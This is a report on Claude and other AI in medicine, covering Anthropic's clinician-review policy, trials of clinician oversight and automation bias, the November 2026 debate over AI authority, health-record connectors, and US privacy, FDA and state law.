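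The rule fits private life awkwardly. If a woman asks Claude about her mother's blood test, then under the policy's wording she should have a qualified person review the answer before she passes it on to her mother, who might rely on it.

The policy also produces an odd result when a company offers Claude to patients. If the pregnant woman uses a startup's symptom checker that runs on Claude, the startup must have a clinician review the diagnosis before she sees it. She can give the same results to the same model in Anthropic's own app and get the answer immediately, because the policy places its duties on users and in the app she is the user.

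#### What protection she has left

She still has the safeguards Anthropic built into Claude, and some protection that doesn't come from Anthropic. She needs a prescription for antibiotics, so a clinician would have to agree before she started treatment. If a clinician ordered the test in Dario Amodei's story and prescribed the drug, a qualified person checked Claude's suggestion before anyone acted on it. Daniela Amodei's own rule of checking with a licensed professional has the same effect.

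This protection works only when the patient needs a professional's help to act. If Claude wrongly tells her that she has a bacterial infection, her doctor can refuse to prescribe antibiotics. But if it wrongly agrees that she has a virus, she can stay at home without anyone's permission. She can also stop taking a medicine she already has. So a professional is least likely to catch the mistakes that discourage a patient from seeking care, which are also the hardest to detect afterwards.

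### How Anthropic enforces the policy

Anthropic says its Safeguards Team uses detection and monitoring to enforce the policy. The company used to reserve the right to act if it learned that a user had broken the rules, but since November it has needed only to suspect a violation (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*). It may warn the user, limit or slow access, or suspend or close the account, but it doesn't promise to do any of these.

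Anthropic may have to act on suspicion to enforce the review rule, because it can't easily tell when a review is missing. Monitoring might show that an insurer used Claude to write 5,000 refusals in a week. It wouldn't normally show whether a doctor at the insurer read them, since she could do that in other software. Anthropic could ask the insurer for evidence, but the policy doesn't require customers to keep a record of their reviews.

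Anthropic's election rules are easier to monitor because a request for, say, a fake message from a candidate is itself a violation. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that requests violating these rules appeared in about 0.002% of 250,000 conversations from a single week before the elections. A similar analysis of medical conversations could show how often people ask for a diagnosis, but not how many of those diagnoses a professional reviewed.

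Enforcement would do little for a patient using the app. If Anthropic suspended her account for asking about her infection, she would lose access to Claude and still not have a doctor's opinion. She can report a bad answer with the thumbs-down button, but only if she suspects it is bad.

Outsiders can check what the rules are, because Anthropic publishes the policy with links to earlier versions, and ConductAtlas keeps its own dated copies with digital fingerprints that would reveal later changes. ConductAtlas's summaries need more caution, because an AI model writes them and, according to the site, no person has read them.

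Researchers can also test how Claude behaves by sending it invented cases, as the triage researchers did, and counting how often it admits uncertainty or tells the patient to see a doctor. They would need access to a hospital's or insurer's records to find out whether its staff review Claude's recommendations, and the policy doesn't give them that access.

Anthropic's published rules may not apply to every organization, because it reserves the right to agree different restrictions with certain government customers if it considers the safeguards adequate. A patient in a public health programme therefore can't be sure from the policy alone which rules apply to her case. If her insurer tells her that it used AI to refuse a treatment, she can ask who reviewed the decision, but Anthropic's policy doesn't require the insurer to answer.

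## Does review by a clinician catch the AI's mistakes?

The usage policy's review requirement protects a patient only if the reviewer notices a mistake and has the time and authority to correct it. In experiments, clinicians accepted many wrong answers from AI and rejected many correct ones. The most encouraging results come from Kenya and Sweden, where clinicians did more than approve or reject the AI's answer.

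### Kenyan clinics where the AI checks the clinician

At Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, clinicians decide first and an AI tool checks their work, which reverses the usual roles. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a supervised internship and then treat patients on their own.

AI Consult runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o inside Penda's electronic health record software. When a clinical officer finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the tool reads the notes and shows a coloured signal. Green means no concerns, and yellow marks a comment she can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up she must acknowledge before continuing, but she can still keep her decision.

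*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had an AI decision-support tool with 49 who did not, over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians rated a random sample of the visits without knowing which group each came from. During the main seven weeks, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. OpenAI funded the study, and its staff helped analyse the results.

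In the first month, clinicians who saw the tool's red alerts left them unresolved almost as often as colleagues whose alerts the software recorded but hid. Penda made the software faster, had experienced users coach the others, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert then fell from 35–40% to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the group with hidden alerts.

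A later randomized trial could not confirm that fewer errors on paper mean healthier patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency care or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

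Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits did judge the diagnoses and treatment plans to be better in the AI group.

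Experts also examined 1,000 red alerts. They rated the AI's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 of them, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Even after subtracting every case that could have involved poor advice or too much obedience, clinicians didn't fully follow good advice in at least 439 of those, so blind trust was not the main problem at Penda.

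A clinician who responds to an alert can do things the software can't, such as listen to a patient's chest. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Njeri, a clinical officer, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant, a sign of a possible heart defect. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch a problem she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Like Dario Amodei's story about his sister, this is a single success, but here the person who received the AI's advice could examine the patient.

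### Swedish mammograms

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. A trial of 105,915 women compared this with a system in which AI estimated the risk of cancer in each scan. The AI sent scans to one or two radiologists depending on that risk and marked suspicious areas, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. A radiologist still looked at every scan and decided whether to call the woman back.

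*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) presented the full results in *The Lancet* in January, the same month as Anthropic's event. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for screening with two radiologists, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. The trial's main purpose was to show that screening with AI was no worse.

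According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, earlier results from the same trial showed a 44% cut in readings. So the women in the AI group got a better test with less human review. The radiologists focused on the scans most likely to show cancer, whereas a rule requiring the same review of every output would spread their attention evenly.

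The AI had a narrower task than Claude does. It checked one kind of image for one disease, and the researchers could follow the women for two years to see what it had missed. Nobody has comparable figures for a chatbot that answers questions about fevers, rashes and blood tests.

### What doctors do with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested for it in 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

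Doctors given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the error-free set and 76.1% with the flawed set. Only half of the cases in the flawed set contained errors, so if the other half were unaffected, the drop on the cases with errors was about twice as large as these averages suggest.

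The doctors in the trial had about 12 minutes per case and were free to ignore the AI or not consult it at all. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% consulted it. A doctor who approves 60 recommendations an hour has far less time to notice a mistake. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether a system that is wrong half the time is worse than no AI.

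Experience helps clinicians catch an AI's mistakes, but not reliably. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

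People are also more likely to defer to a machine when its answer is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review. Links to sources should make checking easier, and Anthropic promotes them to hospitals for that reason. But Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* that these links can also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

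In that study, 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions each. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows where the gains and losses came from.

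| CORA's answer | Doctor's first answer | Decisions | Correct after seeing CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 473 | 467 |
| Correct | Wrong | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Correct | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **736** | **608** |

CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the doctor ended up with the right answer in 31 of them, about a third. In another 17, the doctor started with the right answer but gave it up. In the remaining 44, the doctor was wrong from the start and never found the right answer. Better resistance to bad advice would not have helped in those 44 cases, because the doctor didn't know the answer either.

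Citations made a large difference in the 48 decisions where the doctor was right and CORA was wrong. Doctors who thought at least one source supported CORA abandoned their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 for those who saw no support. The numbers are small, and doctors who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined to think its sources supported it. Still, most people would say that a reviewer who opens a source and finds that it seems to support the answer has done a meaningful review.

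A trial with lung pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, is more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) covers 5,264 readings with AI assistance. The AI was wrong in only 120, and in 12 of these a pathologist adopted its error and gave a worse diagnosis as a result. The pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other 108 errors, since they may have made mistakes of their own. But overall, assistance corrected 477 diagnoses and made 32 correct ones wrong.

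Reviewers find it harder to spot something the AI has left out than a mistake on the screen, because they have to think of the missing item themselves. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, updated July 2026) tested AI systems on 100 real cases that general doctors had sent to specialists for advice. Following the AI's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to suggest a necessary test.

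### Whether clinicians lose the skill to disagree

A reviewer who relies on AI every day may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence is a study of four Polish centres, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The centres had introduced AI that highlights possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

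The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a decline of six percentage points within months was alarming. Critics have suggested other explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Doctors who examine far more patients may miss more growths because they are tired or rushed. The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so it can't separate the effect of using AI from the effect of a heavier workload.

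Korom and colleagues found that at Penda, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, but stayed at 45–50% among those who couldn't. The clinicians who saw the alerts may have become better at medicine, or they may only have learned to write notes that drew fewer red responses.

The order of work could explain why the two results differ. A Penda clinician has to settle on a diagnosis before the AI comments, so she keeps practising that skill. A doctor who expects the software to draw a box around each polyp can search less carefully. No experiment has yet compared the two designs for long enough to test this.

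### When AI alone does better than a doctor with AI

An early trial cast doubt on the idea that a doctor and a model that make different mistakes should do better together than either does alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

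One explanation was that the doctors didn't know how to use a chatbot well. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested, with 70 American doctors, a version of GPT-4 built to compare its own diagnosis with the doctor's and set out where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who got it as a second opinion scored 75% on their initial answers and 82% after seeing it. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either group's final score.

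The second opinions were not fully independent. The researchers instructed the model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced it anyway.

Wu and colleagues found that the gap remained with a newer model. In their randomized study, 101 American generalists wrote treatment plans with or without AI, including GPT-5.4. The plans were better with AI, but they still scored below those of many AI systems working alone. Doctors using the chatbot exchanged only 1.8 messages with it per case on average, and they often left out useful recommendations it had made. The doctors also knew things that the AI had missed, and if they had included its recommendations, the combined plans would have beaten both their own plans and the AI's.

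A short calculation shows when review improves accuracy. Suppose an AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, reviewers correct a share *c* of its mistakes, and they wrongly overrule a share *o* of its correct answers. Review helps only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *o*

In the dermatology study, CORA was wrong in 12.5% of cases. Doctors who used it ended up right in 34% of those cases, and ended up wrong in 10.4% of the cases where CORA was right. As a share of all cases, the doctor was right and CORA wrong in 4.2%, and the reverse was true in 9.1%. CORA alone would have scored 87.5%, about five points more than the doctors who used it.

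Reviewers must correct more mistakes than they introduce, which becomes harder as models improve. If an AI is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers still correct a third of its mistakes, they do more harm than good if they wrongly overrule more than about 0.7% of its correct answers. Reviewers also find it harder to stay alert when mistakes are rare.

The formula wrongly treats all mistakes as equal. A reviewer who catches one missed case of sepsis may do more good than ten unnecessary blood tests do harm. CORA's lead over the doctors is also specific to those multiple-choice questions. On open-ended questions from recent case reports, which the model could not have seen in training, CORA scored 62.2% with the same family of models. In all these experiments, somebody had already examined the patient and written down the findings.

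### Should a clinician always have the last word?

Eric Topol, a cardiologist, and Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, have argued that AI should do some work without a doctor. Guts and Growth's *The Future of Medicine* (2025) relays their article on studies in which AI alone did better than doctors working with AI. Topol and Rajpurkar want health systems to work out which tasks suit a person, a machine or both. They don't propose replacing doctors altogether.

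Where no qualified reviewer is available, a rule that requires one may also leave a patient with no advice at all. Agweyu and colleagues note that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Such a patient's alternative to an unreviewed answer is nothing, and in Wu and colleagues' cases every AI system they tested was less dangerous than doing nothing. But their test assumed that somebody had written up the case properly and would carry out the advice. In the Oxford study, members of the public who described their own symptoms did no better with a chatbot than without one.

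AI is best suited to working alone on narrow tasks where someone can later count its errors. Reading the lowest-risk mammograms is one such task, though even the Swedish trial had a radiologist read each scan. A diagnosis like Daniela Amodei's is a poor candidate because many illnesses are possible, the AI can't examine the patient, and a false reassurance may go undiscovered.

Raja-Elie Abdulnour, an intensive care doctor who edits NEJM Clinician, takes a position between the enthusiasts and the sceptics. In an interview with ReachMD, he warned that doctors who trust AI completely risk "believing a false recommendation". Kauderer-Abrams also wanted people to check Claude's work, but he tied that advice to the state of the technology "today". If the technology's current limits are the only reason for review, then review should end for each task once good trials show that the AI does better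 alone.

Other reasons to keep a responsible clinician would still hold after such a trial. A patient may want someone who can explain a decision and answer for it. She may also want help weighing the risks of treatment against those of waiting, which a more accurate diagnosis doesn't settle. These are good reasons, but they don't require the clinician to approve every output or justify a review so hurried that its main effect is to provide someone to blame.

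### The dispute of November 2026

Ten months after the event in San Francisco, Dario Amodei's views on human control became the subject of a public argument. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios on 25 November that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. By her account, they think that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this with self-driving cars, which people should use if the statistics show they are safer.

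Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei, who told the *New York Times* in February 2026, a month after he told his sister's story, that people would want AI to take over decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", although society would need time to adapt. He has also said that there will be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

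Rivals took the opposite side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, and that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. According to Castro's Newsweek article, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), he said Axios had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He said automating such work could bring economic gains and sometimes save lives, but that it might have to slow down or stop where it threatened severe job losses or where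 AI helped build its successors without enough supervision.

Amodei accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control while building much the same products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

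Those remarks are easier to reconcile with his reply than the headlines suggest, because a person can oppose government by AI and still want AI to make some life-critical decisions. By his distinction, diagnosing an infection is a task, so his denial does not rule out Claude one day diagnosing patients and choosing their treatment without a clinician. Anthropic's current policy forbids organizations to use Claude this way.

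The distinction is harder to apply when one patient's care affects another's. An AI that decides which of 200 patients a clinic sees first is completing a task, but it is also distributing a scarce service according to somebody's priorities. So is an insurer's system that applies one interpretation of "medically necessary" to a million people. A nurse or doctor who reviews these decisions one at a time may find each one reasonable and miss that the system consistently puts the same kind of patient last.

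## What keeps capable models out of clinics?

Dario Amodei thinks progress has stalled on letting Claude read clinics' records, which has to happen before a clinic can decide how much authority to give Claude. Buntz reports that Amodei ended his remarks by describing "a huge overhang where a lot is possible", meaning a gap between what models can already do and what is in use. He blamed the gap on "security, legal, various kinds of software plumbing". He suggested that doctors could eventually use Claude to help choose tests, but said structural barriers stood in the way.

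AI was already common in American medicine in 2026. Garewal (2026), in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*, cites an American Medical Association survey that put the share of physicians using it at 81%. In Anthropic's *Q&A with Seth Hain, SVP of R&D at Epic*, Hain says that 85% of the organizations working with Epic, the dominant maker of electronic health record software, already use AI in production. Both figures cover AI of any kind, including tools that only write notes, so they don't show how many doctors get a second opinion from a model that has read the patient's whole record.

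### Collecting the records

Daniela Amodei had to compile her data by hand because the consumer app had no link to her doctors' systems. American patients' records are usually scattered across clinics, hospitals and laboratories, each of which may have its own online portal for viewing results. Her brother said the average patient might not figure out how to do what she did, and that this could lead to disparities in care.

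The HealthEx connector, announced the day before he spoke, automates much of the work. Kahn and HLTH's *HealthEx and Anthropic Partner to Bring Personal Health Records Directly to Claude* (2026) describe the steps:

1. The patient switches on the connector in Claude and proves who she is with biometrics and a government-issued ID.
2. She connects her patient portal logins, and HealthEx combines the records from her different providers.
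3. When she asks a question, Claude requests only the categories of data that seem relevant, such as medications or recent laboratory reports.
4. If it isn't clear what is relevant, Claude can ask whether she wants it to look further back.

Claude makes these requests through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic developed for linking AI to outside data. PromptArmor, which assesses the security of such connectors, lists separate functions for medications, lab results, vital signs, allergies, immunizations, conditions and care plans, and one for general search.

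Retrieving only some categories of a patient's records protects privacy, but it can weaken a second opinion. Suppose a pregnant woman asks about a fever, and Claude retrieves her recent blood tests and medications. A doctor's note from three years ago records repeated kidney infections, which would make a bacterial cause more likely. Claude won't see that note unless it also searches for it, but would already have it if she had uploaded her whole file.

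The connector also had early problems. evestel's *Claude Healthcare quick impressions* describes a user's experience with it the week after the conference, including forgotten passwords, timeouts and 16 separate prompts to click through. The user's primary care doctor kept records in Medent, a system that wasn't connected, so several years of test results were missing. Exporting those results and uploading them by hand worked much better, and within seconds Claude had charted three years of cholesterol readings. This is one person's experience of a new product, but the missing results are a more serious problem than the clicking, because a patient may not notice that a summary leaves out her main doctor's records.

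Access improved during the year. HIT Consultant reports that HealthEx, in a later link to Meta's Muse models, uses a federal framework for exchanging health data to find a patient's records automatically once she has proved her identity. In November athenahealth, another large EHR company, let its patients connect their official records to Claude, according to Pennic's *athenahealth Launches athenaPatient MCP to Bridge Official Patient Records into Anthropic’s Claude* (2026). That connection still required a paid Claude subscription. OpenAI had included its free plan when it opened record connections to American adults in July, according to Paubox's *ChatGPT Health launches nationwide but medical records not HIPAA protected* (2026).

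Price is therefore only part of the inequality. Pennic cites an August Pew Research Center survey in which 34% of American adults had used AI assistants for health purposes, but asking about a symptom is much easier than assembling a medical history. The people best placed to assemble one have portal accounts, an accepted ID, confidence with software and spare time. People who can't afford a doctor have few records to connect. A patient who sees six specialists probably has the most to gain from a combined record, but also has the most logins to track down.

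### Inside the clinic's own software

If Claude works inside the clinic's EHR, the patient doesn't have to collect anything. Kauderer-Abrams told MedCity News that the EHR is "the main home base for patients" and that bringing Anthropic's products there was critical.

Elation Health had already done this for primary care doctors. Before a visit, a clinician can click a button such as "Summarize last three visits", and Claude writes a summary with links to the underlying notes and results. According to Anthropic's *Elation Health delivers faster clinical insights with Claude*, the median wait for the first results fell by 61% after Elation switched from another company's model, from 26 seconds to about ten. Elation uses Claude Haiku 4.5, which is smaller and faster than the Opus 4.5 that Anthropic promoted in January.

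Elation's engineers connected Claude to their internal test versions in three days and gave it to all users over about two weeks. They already had a working feature and a system for searching charts, so a hospital starting from nothing would need longer. Still, integration can be quick when the company that owns the EHR wants the model there. Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26* says more than 46,000 clinicians use Elation's platform and that use of the feature had tripled since the change, while Anthropic says it had doubled. Neither gives figures on summary errors or patient outcomes.

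Epic's position matters far more, because so many hospitals depend on its software. Its staff use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but Epic also builds its own AI features. *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Ochsner Health in Louisiana became the first to use Epic's new AI tool for outpatient visits in August 2026. Because Epic controls access to the record and sells its own AI, it has a commercial reason to favour its own product, though it also has to answer to hospitals that want a choice.

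OpenAI announced on 1 September that hospitals could bring patient information from Epic into ChatGPT for Healthcare. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) lists HCA Healthcare, Cedars-Sinai and Boston Children's Hospital among the launch partners. Physicians working with OpenAI rated its answers safe in 99.1% of 4,363 ratings, or all but about 39. Most of the tasks were the kind Elation's tool does, such as reviewing a chart before a visit.

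*Optum Partners with Anthropic to Deploy Claude Across Healthcare Claims* (Pennic, 2026) reports that Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, agreed in July to deploy Claude in its healthcare and claims operations. *Abridge Scales Clinical Intelligence Agent Enterprise-Wide Across 300+ Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026) reports that Abridge, which Anthropic named as a partner in January, announced in August that it was extending a decision-support tool connected to patients' charts across more than 300 health systems. So by late 2026, software integration was a weaker explanation for the overhang than it had been in January, at least at large organizations.

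Kauderer-Abrams told MedCity News that Claude could give small rural hospitals some of the specialist expertise they lack, and that this was "certainly higher performing than not having it at all". He said Anthropic was just starting to work with such hospitals, and the company doesn't appear to have reported a working deployment since then. His baseline is too low, because a rural doctor without Claude can still phone a specialist or transfer the patient. Penda's clinics in Kenya needed coaching and faster software before their staff acted on more of the AI's warnings, and a hospital with few staff may struggle to provide either. The Rural Health Information Hub lists a North Carolina project, funded in September, to help rural clinics use AI.

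### When HIPAA stops applying

HIPAA can protect one copy of a blood test result and not another. If a hospital puts the result into a Claude account covered by a business associate agreement, both the hospital and Anthropic have duties under the law. If the patient downloads the same result and gives it to the consumer app, HIPAA no longer covers that copy, though it still covers the hospital's.

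The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains in *Does a HIPAA Covered Entity bear Liability* that HIPAA protection ends when data goes, at the patient's request, to an app that is neither a healthcare organization covered by HIPAA nor its business associate. Protection continues if the provider supplied the app or the app works on the provider's behalf.

HIPAA does little to keep records away from consumer chatbots. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *OCR Issues Five New HIPAA FAQs on Health Information Apps* (2019) describes official advice that a provider must generally send records to the app a patient chooses, even if the provider doubts the app's security. The provider is not liable under HIPAA for what happens to the records afterwards.

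Other laws still apply. The law firm Epstein Becker Green points to the Federal Trade Commission's powers against deceptive practices and rules on reporting breaches of health data, as well as state privacy laws such as California's. If Anthropic trained models on health records after promising not to, the commission could treat that as deception. But the promise is voluntary, and a court could still order the company to hand over a patient's records, or hackers could steal them.

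Privacy campaigners consider this too weak. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, no relation to the software company), said of OpenAI's service that "ChatGPT can change the terms of its service at any time", according to EPIC's *The Record* (2026). *The Higher Floor*, published by b.well, which supplies the record connections for ChatGPT Health, argues that leaving HIPAA doesn't necessarily leave patients with weak protection. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Its reasoning is sound but incomplete, because a regulator can punish a company for breaking a strict privacy promise more easily than it can stop the company from making a looser one next year.

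### What the FDA leaves to doctors

The FDA regulates some medical software as a device, so its maker may need the agency's clearance before selling it. Six days before Amodei spoke, the FDA revised its guidance on when software that advises clinicians doesn't count as a device. On 29 January it replaced that version with the current one, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The guidance isn't binding, but it shows companies how the agency interprets the law.

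Under a 2016 law, software is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces in full:

- it doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart trace;
- it works from medical information, such as symptoms, laboratory results and published guidelines;
- it supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
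- it enables that professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's examples come remarkably close to the Amodei story.

| What the software does | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Gives a doctor a ranked list of tests to consider, based on the patient's symptoms | Not a device, if she can review the basis |
| Suggests one antibiotic to a doctor, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Device rules not enforced, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met |
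| Does the same, but also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose a bacterial infection | Device |
| Predicts a patient's risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Device |
| Makes recommendations to patients or their carers | Device, though the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules |

Amodei said AI was being blocked from helping doctors choose tests. The FDA had left room for this use, so a requirement for FDA clearance may not have been one of the reasons.

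The fourth condition is harder to meet for a language model than for simpler software. The FDA recommends that the maker state whom the product is for and what information it needs, and describe in plain language how it works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also point out missing or unexpected information about the patient. A program that checks for drug interactions can do all this because it applies a known list. Claude can show the doctor which blood results it used and link to a guideline, but Anthropic can't supply a clinical study for every question a doctor might ask. Claude's explanation may also leave out what led it to answer "bacterial". The FDA accepts other ways of meeting the condition, which gives companies some freedom but not much certainty about what will qualify.

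The test concerns what the software enables a doctor to do, not whether she does it, so a program doesn't become a device because she never opens the sources. Anthropic's own rule, by contrast, requires a qualified person to review such advice. The FDA does take account of automation bias, and it warns that this bias gets worse when there is no time to consider other information, so it doesn't allow software for urgent decisions to meet the fourth condition.

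But the FDA hasn't defined "time-critical", as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out. A program that warns of sepsis in a deteriorating patient surely qualifies. One that advises starting antibiotics within 48 hours, as Claude reportedly did, is harder to classify, because the doctor would have time to read the results and order a culture but not to wait a week for a specialist. So the uses where AI might save the most lives are also the most likely to need FDA review. This is reasonable, because people have the least time to correct a wrong answer in those cases.

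Covington also notes that the guidance concentrates on tools for professionals. How the FDA treats software for patients depends largely on what the company intends it to do. In January, Anthropic gave modest purposes for its consumer links, but the FDA may also consider advertising and statements by a company's representatives when judging intent. A chief executive's story about a diagnosis could in principle count as evidence, though one anecdote is unlikely to be decisive.

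### California's rules for insurers and chatbots

States regulate insurance and medical licences, and California has gone further than most in applying those powers to AI. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows health insurers to use AI in deciding whether care is medically necessary, but the AI may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on that ground. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field may make that decision. The software must consider the patient's own history and circumstances and may not rely solely on group data.

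California's law is stricter than Anthropic's policy about delays. If Claude keeps asking a clinic for more documents, the insurer using it may not clearly break Anthropic's rules, but the resulting delay could be illegal in California. The law may not help people whose employers fund their own health plans, as many large employers do, because federal law generally prevents states from regulating those plans.

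AB 489 took effect in January 2026, days before Anthropic's launch. It prohibits companies from using words or design features that suggest an AI system's advice comes from a licensed human professional. A chatbot called "Dr Claude" that claimed years of hospital experience would be an obvious target. Such false authority matters because people judge advice partly by who seems to be giving it. The law doesn't stop an openly artificial chatbot from telling a patient that her infection looks bacterial, and it doesn't require the answer to be right.

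Neither law would have stopped Daniela Amodei's doctors from using Claude as a second reader. But a company that sells across the country has to check the rules in every state. The association that represents American medical schools and teaching hospitals lists the patchwork of state laws among the barriers to using AI (Rosenstein, *AAMC Responds to HHS RFI on Accelerating Use of AI in Clinical Care*).

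### Who pays for a mistake

Suppose a doctor thinks a pregnant patient has a virus, and Claude suggests a bacterial infection. In an American malpractice case, the court would ask whether the doctor gave the care a reasonably competent colleague would have given, and whether any failure to do so injured the patient. Claude's opinion doesn't replace that test, though the details are uncertain because courts have decided few cases about AI advice.

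If the doctor follows Claude and it is wrong, she can't excuse herself by blaming the software when a careful colleague would have spotted the error. Ignoring correct advice isn't necessarily negligent, since she may have had good reasons to disagree, but the patient's lawyer can show the jury that she was warned. That evidence will become more damaging as more doctors use such tools, because juries may start to regard checking them as ordinary care.

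These risks encourage doctors to use AI to confirm what they already planned to do. That wastes much of its value, since a second opinion changes a patient's care only when it differs from the first. To protect herself, a doctor may also order every test the AI mentions. A urine culture does little harm, but a biopsy or a series of CT scans could do quite a lot.

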